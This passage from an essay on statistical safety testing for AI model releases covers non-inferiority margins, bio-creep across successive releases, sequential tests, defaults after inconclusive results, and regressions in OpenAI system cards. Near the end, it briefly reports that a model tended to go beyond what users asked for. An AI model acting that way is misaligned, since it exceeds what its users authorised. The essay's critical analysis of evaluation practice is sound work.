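People can also check the judge's work. In the running example, they could read all 460 answers that the judge marked as harmful, then sample the rest for harmful answers it missed. If they read 500 of the candidate's answers that the judge marked as harmless and find no harmful ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the share of such answers that are harmful. Adding this to the interval's upper bound of 0.81 pp gives about 1.4 pp, so 500 checks are not enough to support a margin of 1 pp. About 1,600 checks with no missed answers would be enough. This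 calculation is cautious because it assumes the judge missed no harmful answers from the current model.

For errors that depend on the format, *Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends testing models in both formats and in the configurations people will use. It also recommends checking that safety instructions reach each part of a scaffold. A developer who requires the candidate to pass under each method doesn't have to decide which method is right, but will ship fewer candidates.

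### Rare and severe answers

Two models can have the same average while one of them occasionally gives much worse answers. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, designed a test for this and registered it before the main runs. The test first checks whether two models are equivalent in average severity, both across all answers and across the worst tenth. If they are, it checks whether extreme answers become rare more slowly in one model than in the other.

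The measure for the last question is the tail index. If it is zero, answers become exponentially rarer as they get worse. If it is positive, the decline is slower, so extremely bad answers are more common than one would expect from the moderately bad ones. If it is negative, there is a limit to how bad answers get.

Zhou applied the test to four small open models. Each continued 30,000 passages of text, some of which can prompt abusive replies, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations. Only one of the six pairs passed the equivalence tests for both the average score and the worst tenth of scores. Two other pairs had equivalent averages, but the data did not show that their worst tenths were equivalent. An evaluator who had tested only the averages would have treated the models within each of these three pairs as interchangeable.

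In the one pair that passed, the tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the registered minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou describes this as no detected effect, which does not show that there is none. He puts the chance of detecting a difference of exactly 0.10 at about 46%, assuming about 1,570 scores above the threshold where the tail starts. But the final comparison uses the top 1% of 30,000 scores, or about 300 per model, which is below the protocol's own minimum of 500. With 300 scores, the same standard error formula gives a chance closer to 6%, and the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more. It therefore provides almost no evidence that models with similar averages have similar extremes.

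The protocol prevented three false alarms. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the increase was 0.009. The models also seemed to have very heavy tails, but only because the classifier's scores piled up near their maximum of 1. Finally, one pair of models seemed to differ at one of the five thresholds tried, but the estimate was unstable at neighbouring thresholds. Someone who wanted to block a release could have cited any of these results as evidence of hidden danger.

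For release decisions, a separate margin for severe answers is easier to use than a tail index. Suppose 2 of the current model's 10,000 answers are severe, such as working instructions for a weapon, compared with 6 of the candidate's. The rate has tripled, but the increase is only 0.04 percentage points, which is easy to miss when the overall rate of harmful answers rises by 0.6 points. If one severe answer does as much damage as 100 ordinary harmful ones, the four additional severe answers do about seven times as much damage as the other 56 additional answers combined.

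A margin for severe answers has to be small, so testing against it takes many prompts. Suppose the margin is 0.02 pp and exactly one of the two models gives a severe answer on 0.04% of prompts. If the models are equally safe, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 61,800 prompts. For much rarer outcomes, no practical number of prompts will be enough, and the developer has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the model can cause the harm.

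### Ten small steps

Supporters of a zero margin point out that small losses can add up if developers compare each candidate only with its predecessor. The table shows ten releases that together raise the harmful-compliance rate from 2% to 8%, in steps of 0.6 pp. It compares the results of testing each release against its predecessor and against the original model, using a margin of 1 pp in both cases. It assumes that each test observes the true difference and has the same standard error as the 10,000-prompt test.

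| Release | Harmful-compliance rate | Worse than predecessor by | Verdict | Worse than original by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.6 pp | Ship | 0.6 pp | Ship |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.6 pp | Ship | 1.2 pp | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.6 pp | Ship | 1.8 pp | Do not ship |
| 10 | 8.0% | 0.6 pp | Ship | 6.0 pp | Do not ship |

With a fixed reference, the second release does not qualify for shipping. Without one, each release has about a 94% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is a little over half. A developer who replaces each failed candidate with a similar one will eventually have ten releases that pass.

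The same thing can happen in medicine, where researchers call it bio-creep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. An observational study of registered and published trials reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. It also notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

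Repeated comparisons can also change what a product is for. Makers of medical devices in the United States can get clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, which may have been cleared the same way. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a test cleared in 2008 for identifying where a tumour originated back through software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders to a 1995 test for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

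The closest parallel to AI releases is medical software that learns from new data. Its makers can update it far more easily than a drug or a physical device, so a regulator may have to judge many small changes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng et al., 2019) simulated several policies for approving such updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that do not guarantee a limit on the rate of mistaken approvals.

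Repeated testing is part of the reason. If a developer proposes 20 updates, each worse by exactly the margin, and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. That update may then become the standard for the next one. Feng and colleagues also simulated two policies that limit mistaken approvals over the whole series of updates instead of in each test. Both policies kept bio-creep under control without making it much harder to approve beneficial updates. These simulated results are encouraging, but real language models face users and attackers who change their behaviour after each release.

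The ten-release example shows the worst case the margin permits, not a forecast. Developers also make models safer. Anthropic's own figures, for example, show Claude Opus 4.1 refusing more harmful requests than its predecessor. Small losses and gains would partly cancel out. But losses accumulate if there is consistent pressure in one direction, such as pressure to make models refuse less, and comparing each release only with its predecessor won't reveal the total.

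### What subgroup margins and a fixed reference cost

Supporters of the non-inferiority rule reply that these problems are not a reason to reject margins. If an average hides a worsening on one subject, the developer should set a margin for each subject. If small losses add up, the developer should compare every candidate with the same early model. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends addressing bio-creep by basing margins partly on the original trials against a placebo.

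The reply is sound, but it requires more testing. The table shows how many pairs of answers a developer needs with a margin of 1 percentage point if 1.6% of answers change in every group. The groups in the last row are ten subjects, each tested in three scaffolds.

| Test | Both models equally safe | Candidate 0.6 pp worse in every group |
|---|---|---|
| One overall margin, 80% power | 990 | 6,170 |
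| Ten subjects, 80% power for each | 9,900 | 61,700 |
| Ten subjects, 80% chance of passing all | 21,400 | 134,000 |
| Thirty groups, 80% chance of passing all | 80,000 | 499,000 |

The second row understates the testing required, because an acceptable candidate would rarely pass all ten tests. For it to have an 80% chance of passing them all, the test for each subject needs a power of about 98%.

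The developer can reduce the number of prompts needed by setting a wider margin for each subject than for the overall result. With a margin of 1 pp overall and 2 pp for each of ten subjects, a candidate that is 0.6 pp worse in every subject needs about 10,900 prompts for an 80% chance of passing every subject test. That is close to the size of the running example, and a test that size would easily detect a worsening of 12 pp on medical fraud. A worsening of 1.5 pp on a single subject, which is within that subject's margin, would pass a little over a third of the time. The developer also has to choose the subjects before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that looks much worse.

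A fixed reference has a different drawback, because each accepted loss leaves less room for the next. If the first release is 0.6 pp worse than the original, a second model that is exactly as safe as the first release needs about 6,170 prompts for 80% power against the original, compared with 990 against its predecessor. If the second model is another 0.3 pp worse, it needs about 98,000 prompts against the original and about 2,000 against its predecessor. These sample sizes are calculated on the assumption that 1.6% of answers still differ from the original model's. The candidate's answers will probably differ more often from an old model's than from a recent one's, and twice as many changed answers require twice as many prompts.

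Dividing the permitted loss among future releases would be worse. To keep the total loss below 1 pp over ten releases, the developer could set a margin of 0.1 pp for each, but every test would then need about 99,000 prompts even if the models were equally safe.

The developer also has to keep the original model available and run it on any new prompts. If attackers have since found tricks that easily defeat the original model, its harmful-compliance rate on those prompts will be high, and a candidate will look good by comparison. Setting a maximum rate for the candidate itself, such as 3%, avoids this problem.

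A fixed reference also allows models to get worse again after they have improved. If the original model answered 2% of harmful requests and the current one answers 1%, a candidate that answers 2.5% could still pass against the original with a margin of 1 percentage point. Requiring the candidate to pass against both models prevents this.

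## What should follow an inconclusive result

When a test does not show which of two models is better, every option has a downside for someone. If the developer ships the candidate, any additional harmful answers could hurt people. If it keeps the current model, the developer and some users miss out on the benefits of the new one. Further testing costs money and delays the decision. A developer that has not decided in advance who should bear these consequences will have to decide shortly before a launch, when the pressure to ship is greatest.

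The right response to an inconclusive result depends on its cause. The 1,000-prompt result is inconclusive because its interval contains the margin of 1 percentage point, so testing more prompts could settle it. The worsening of 0.6 percentage points in the 10,000-prompt test is real but below the margin, and more prompts could not make it larger.

### When the worsening is real but below the margin

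Under the non-inferiority rule, the 10,000-prompt result means "ship". A developer that uses *AgentAssay*'s rule, or is reluctant to ship any model it knows to be worse, needs to decide beforehand what to do with such a result. It has three reasonable choices.

The first option is to ship the candidate model and record the loss. The record should include the interval, the topics of the newly harmful answers, and the total change since a fixed earlier model.

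The second is to fix the problem if that takes little work. One person can spend a day or two reading the 110 answers that turned harmful. If most of them concern one kind of request, a filter or some additional training may remove them. The developer should not judge the repair on the same 110 prompts, because it chose them for their harmful answers, and some of those answers were harmful by chance. If a fifth of the prompts would get a safe answer on a second attempt without any repair, a useless repair would seem to remove 22 harmful answers. The repaired model is a new candidate and needs a full test, preferably on new prompts.

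The third is to refer the decision to a named person who has the authority to hold the release and must decide by a set date. This person should judge whether the candidate's benefits justify a harm of known size, since more testing would only postpone that judgement.

### What each default action rewards

The evaluation has three possible verdicts, but at any given time the developer either releases the candidate or does not, so inconclusive cases are decided by a default action. The table shows how often two candidates are released under each default, using the non-inferiority rule with a margin of 1 pp and assuming that 1.6% of answers change. One candidate is truly 0.6 pp worse, which is acceptable, and the other is truly 1.4 pp worse, which is not.

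| Prompts | 0.6 pp worse, default is to ship | 0.6 pp worse, default is to hold | 1.4 pp worse, default is to ship | 1.4 pp worse, default is to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 26% | 74% | under 1% |
| 4,000 | nearly 100% | 64% | 36% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 94% | 6% | under 1% |

If the default is to ship, a developer with a bad candidate does best with a small test, because the candidate has a 74% chance of being released after 1,000 prompts but only 6% after 10,000. If the default is to hold, a small test mostly hurts developers with acceptable candidates, who can improve their chances by running more prompts. Holding is therefore the better default where the developer controls the size of the test.

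If the default is to hold, the developer also has a reason to widen the margin. With a margin of 1.3 pp, the 1,000-prompt result would have been "ship" without testing any more prompts. The default therefore works as intended only if the developer has registered the margin in advance.

A developer that refers every inconclusive result to a reviewer still faces the choice. If the reviewer approves nine in ten of them regardless of the data, the candidate that is 1.4 percentage points worse still has a 67% chance of release after 1,000 prompts. The developer can check for this by publishing how often its reviewers approve inconclusive results.

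A software setting can also determine what happens by default after an inconclusive result. *AgentAssay* reports such a result with exit code 2. Automated build systems treat any code other than 0 as a failure, so the change is blocked until someone acts. But a team can configure code 2 as a warning, which lets the change through.

### Extending the test

Running more prompts after an imprecise result and testing again gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. Suppose the candidate is worse by exactly the margin. After 1,000 prompts, it has a 5% chance of a favourable interval. After another 1,000, the combined data again have a 5% chance of producing one. Both intervals are favourable about 2% of the time, so the chance of at least one is about 8%. If the developer instead adds 9,000 prompts, the second result depends less on the first, and the chance of at least one favourable interval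 is about 9%. A developer that kept extending the test without limit would eventually get a favourable interval.

*CELEUS* (2026), which describes a method for testing models on fewer items, makes the same criticism of much of the earlier work on efficient evaluation. The intervals in that work may not stay valid if an evaluator keeps checking them and stops testing when the data look right.

A developer that plans two looks at the data can keep the total risk of wrongly shipping within 5% by requiring the estimate to be 1.96 standard errors below the margin at each look, instead of 1.645. A developer that planned only one look has already used the full 5%. It can still extend the test, but it should then report a higher total risk, such as 6% if it requires 2.33 standard errors at the second look.

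Before running more prompts, the developer can estimate the likely result. The estimates in the table start from the 1,000-prompt result of 0.6 pp and use a flat prior and a requirement of 1.96 standard errors.

| Total prompts after the extension | "Ship" | "Do not ship" | Still inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29% | under 1% | 71% |
| 4,000 | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 4% | 30% |
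| 100,000 | 79% | 11% | 10% |

Doubling the test will probably produce another inconclusive result. A larger extension usually gives a verdict, and whether it is worth the cost depends on the value of more information, as calculated earlier. The table allows for the possibility that the true worsening is not 0.6 pp, because planning the extension as if the first estimate were exact would be too optimistic. Tanboga warns of this mistake in medicine, where researchers take an exaggerated effect from a small trial and then make the next trial too small.

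A developer that wants to check the results at any time can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each answer, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same data.

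*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a different, Bayesian view, based on the stopping rule principle that the posterior distribution (what one should believe after seeing the data) does not depend on why the evaluator stopped. The principle is correct, but it does not prevent mistaken releases from becoming more frequent. With a flat prior, a 95% probability that the worsening is below the margin is the same condition as a favourable 90% interval, so a candidate exactly at the margin would still pass about 17% of the time with ten looks.

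One way to reduce the problem is to stop testing once the interval is narrow enough, whatever values it contains. In the running example, a 90% interval of ±0.25 pp takes about 6,900 prompts. The width depends mainly on how many answers change and very little on which way they change, so this rule hardly favours either verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* adds that the method may fail if the evaluator chooses later prompts based on earlier answers, or if the model changes during the test.

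### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test during the Second World War that allows a decision after every observation. *AgentAssay* uses it to reduce the number of times a team has to run an agent. Suppose an agent is acceptable if it passes 90% of its runs and has regressed if it passes only 80%. The team will accept a 5% risk of failing an acceptable agent and a 10% risk of passing a regressed one. The test then works as follows:

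1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each pass, add ln(0.80 / 0.90), or −0.118. After each failure, add ln(0.20 / 0.10), or 0.693. Each number is the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is at a pass rate of 80% than at 90%.
3. If the total falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95), or −2.25, stop and return "pass".
4. If it rises to ln(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.89, stop and return "fail".
5. Otherwise, run the agent again.

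Twenty passes in a row are enough for a verdict of "pass", and five failures in a row are enough for "fail". About six passes offset one failure.

The expected number of runs is the average total at the end divided by the average change per run. For an agent that passes 90% of its runs, the test ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time, so the average final total is about

0.95 × (−2.25) + 0.05 × 2.89 = −1.99

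The average change per run is 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693, or −0.0367, which gives about 54 runs. For an agent that passes 80%, the average final total is 2.38 and the average change is 0.0444, which again gives about 54. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 101 runs:

n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 101

Here 0.3 and 0.4 are the standard deviations of a single run at pass rates of 90% and 80%. Wald's test therefore saves almost half the runs on average, although his formulas slightly understate the number of runs needed because the running total usually overshoots the boundary.

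*AgentAssay* gives different figures for this example: 109 runs for the fixed test, 52 for the acceptable agent and 34 for the regressed one. The sample-size formula it cites for the first figure gives 190. Its formula for the acceptable agent has a sign error and gives minus 54. The figure for the regressed agent is too low, so the saving is about 47%, not the reported 69%. The paper also reports a 78% reduction in runs in its experiments, but a saving of that size is expected when every agent passes every task, because an agent that never fails needs only 20 runs instead of 101.

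Wald's test has no inconclusive verdict, but a limit on the number of runs makes one possible. With *AgentAssay*'s recommended limit of 30, an agent that still passes 90% of its runs gets "pass" only if it has no failures in the first 20 runs or exactly one in the first 26. That happens about 27% of the time, and in nearly all other cases the runs end without a decision. The framework's deployment procedure then calculates the verdict with its ordinary comparison of two versions. That comparison assumes the number of runs was fixed in advance, so Wald's error limits no longer apply.

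Even without a limit, the test only hides the uncertainty about cases in the middle. An agent that passes 85% of its runs takes about 80 runs on average and is roughly as likely to pass as to fail. The same happens in a release decision. Suppose a developer tests "equally safe" against "worse by 1 pp" in the running example, with a 5% risk of shipping the worse model and a 20% risk of rejecting the equally safe one. An equally safe candidate needs about 610 prompts on average instead of 990. A candidate that is 0.6 pp worse still ships only about a quarter of the time, as in the 1,000-prompt test, but otherwise it now gets "do not ship" instead of "inconclusive".

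*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) acknowledges two other drawbacks of sequential methods. Two evaluators testing the same model may stop at different points, which makes results harder to reproduce, and someone still has to choose the margin. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that in staged tests an evaluator can also escalate a case or abstain instead of forcing a verdict.

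### Restricted release with monitoring

A developer can also release the candidate to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compare it with the current model in real use. Suppose the developer expects a million harmful requests over six months and gives the candidate 5% of them. After four weeks, the candidate will have received about 7,700. If the harmful-compliance rate is 2.6% for the candidate and 2.0% for the current model, the 90% interval for the difference will run from about 0.3 to 0.9 pp, so the developer can release the candidate to all users. By then, the trial will have caused about 46 additional harmful answers, compared with about 920 if the developer had started with a full release.

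These figures are valid only if the developer can recognise harmful requests and answers in real traffic, which is harder than scoring a prepared test. The trial also needs a stopping rule, because someone will be watching the results every day.

A developer can also limit a release to a preview for selected partners. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 this way in 2026, at the request of the US government, and continued testing during the preview. Trusted partners are unlikely to send many requests for help with fraud, so such a preview limits the harm but provides little evidence about harmful compliance. It reveals more about how the model behaves in long, legitimate tasks. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making such government-controlled access the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

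Monitoring has limits in either case. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore decide beforehand what it will look for and which result would make it withdraw the model.

### Written rules in medicine and online experiments

Tanboga sorts the results of medical trials into six categories, according to where the 95% interval lies relative to zero and to the smallest effect that matters to patients. The examples below apply these categories to changes in harmful compliance, with a margin of 1 percentage point in each direction. A negative change means the candidate is safer.

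| Category | Position of the interval | Example (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Entirely beyond the margin for benefit | −1.9 to −1.2 |
| Imprecise positive | Excludes zero but contains the margin for benefit | −1.4 to −0.3 |
| Neutral | Contains zero and lies within both margins | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| Negative | Contains zero, narrow, rules out a meaningful benefit but not a meaningful harm | −0.3 to 1.1 |
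| Inconclusive | Contains zero, too wide to rule out effects that matter | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Harmful | Entirely beyond the margin for harm | 1.2 to 1.9 |

The categories separate three kinds of non-significant result that medical papers often all describe as "no significant difference". But they suit a doctor deciding whether to adopt a treatment better than a developer deciding whether to ship a candidate. A "negative" result is usually enough for the doctor to decide, because there is no reason to use a treatment without a meaningful benefit. A developer may accept a candidate that doesn't improve safety, but still needs to know whether it is worse by more than the margin.

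The 1,000-prompt result, from −0.18 to 1.38 pp, could be classed as "negative" or "inconclusive", depending on whether one considers the interval narrow. The categories also include an improvement of uncertain size but not a significant worsening of uncertain size, such as 0.4 to 1.4 pp, so a safety team would have to add that category.

Tanboga also describes conditional equivalence testing, which Campbell and Gustafson published in 2018. It starts with an ordinary significance test. If the difference is not significant, an equivalence test follows, and the result is inconclusive only if neither test is significant. The 1,000-prompt result is inconclusive under this procedure too. The 10,000-prompt result counts as a difference, and the procedure ends without comparing that difference with the margin.

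After an inconclusive trial, researchers sometimes calculate its power using the effect they observed. Tanboga advises against this because the calculation only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, whatever the sample size. The confidence interval already shows how precise the trial was.

Companies that run online experiments have gone further in linking results to actions. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, draws on experience at companies that each run more than 20,000 experiments a year. That is about 55 a day, too many for any committee to discuss every result.

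Eppo's *Recommended Decision Defaults*, part of the documentation for an experimentation platform, lets a company assign one of four actions to each possible result: roll out the winning version, extend the run, discuss with stakeholders, or do not roll out. "Extend the run" is available only if the experiment uses sequential intervals. With a fixed sample, the software changes it to "discuss with stakeholders" so that the platform doesn't recommend a statistically invalid extension. But teams can change the defaults for individual experiments, so the defaults constrain them only if they must record any changes before seeing the results.

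Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* applies the non-inferiority rule to page loading time. With a margin of 50 milliseconds, the team can ship if the interval for the slowdown runs from 5 to 35 milliseconds, but an interval from 5 to 65 is inconclusive.

Spotify recommends that teams new to such measures begin with a test that detects only clear harm. It advises them to move to non-inferiority tests once they have followed a measure through at least a dozen experiments and can say how large a loss they would tolerate. In effect, these teams at first ship after an inconclusive result, and later hold. That is reasonable for page speed, where a company can quickly undo a mistake. A safety team that did the same would ship the models it understands least under its weakest rule.

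A company can also commit in advance to treating a result as inconclusive. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether an AI model could predict from screenshots which of two web pages had won an experiment. The model judged each pair many times, and a prediction counted only if every judgment agreed. Dooskin expected 33 such predictions from the available data but calculated that confirming the method would take about 140. The registered rule therefore did not allow a verdict of "confirmed", and a good result would have counted as "directional" and a bad one as "inconclusive".

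The model was right 75.8% of the time, while always choosing the newer page would have been right 93.9%. Dooskin recorded the result as inconclusive under the registered rule, and the company kept the feature off by default until a larger test.

This default limits the harm if the method does not work, but the rule was lenient in another way, because no result from these data could have counted against the method. The follow-up may also be too small. If the votes agree as often as before, its roughly 300 experiments will produce only about 90 predictions.

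### How developers have handled small regressions

OpenAI's recent system cards show what a developer does when it has not published a margin. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) reported that the new model did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content and self-harm. It also did worse on graphic violence and violent wrongdoing, but OpenAI described those two regressions as having "low statistical significance". OpenAI released the model with additional safeguards against sexual content. An online experiment had found no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would continue monitoring after the launch.

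The regression on graphic violence may have been noise. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a better score for GPT-5.3 Instant than for its predecessor in that category, by then called gore (0.867 against 0.766). A rule that blocked every apparent regression might therefore have held back the model unnecessarily, although OpenAI may also have changed the models or the test in the meantime.

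The May card defines "comparable" as "not statistically significantly different" in an exact McNemar's test. The table shows the five largest falls in the share of acceptable answers.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fall | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | 16.4 pp | Yes |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | 7.7 pp | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 5.7 pp | No |
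| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | 5.1 pp | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | 3.5 pp | No |

OpenAI chose difficult prompts and tested the model without its external safeguards, so these are not the rates users see. Even so, it is odd that the definition classes a fall of 7.7 pp on hate as comparable but not a fall of 5.1 pp on sexual content.

The card gives no sample sizes, but we can roughly estimate the maximum size of the extremism test from its scores. The old model gave no unacceptable answers, so every change was for the worse. Six such changes would have been significant at the 5% level, so there were at most five. These made up 5.7% of the test, so if OpenAI scored each prompt once, the test had at most 88 prompts. Even with 88 prompts, the result is compatible with a true fall of nearly 12 percentage points. By the definitions used here, the result is undecided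 for lack of precision, unless OpenAI would tolerate a fall that large.

OpenAI used the same definition in August 2026, when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Gore and sexual content were again the exceptions. For sexual content, OpenAI again relied on an additional safeguard outside the model.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than its predecessor to go beyond what the user had asked for, but considered the absolute rates low. That is a judgement of practical significance, and readers could assess it more easily if they knew what rate OpenAI would have considered too high.

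Neither the March nor the May card states a margin or what OpenAI would have done if a result had fallen on the wrong side of it. OpenAI may have internal rules, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, it describes its safety evaluations as "one part" of its decisions about safety and deployment.

In some categories, losses have added up over successive releases. In the May card's table, the score for sexual content falls from 0.940 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.857 and then 0.806, so the share of unacceptable answers more than triples, from 6.0% to 19.4%. For sexual content involving minors, the score falls from 0.924 to 0.810 over three releases, and OpenAI counted the last fall as comparable.
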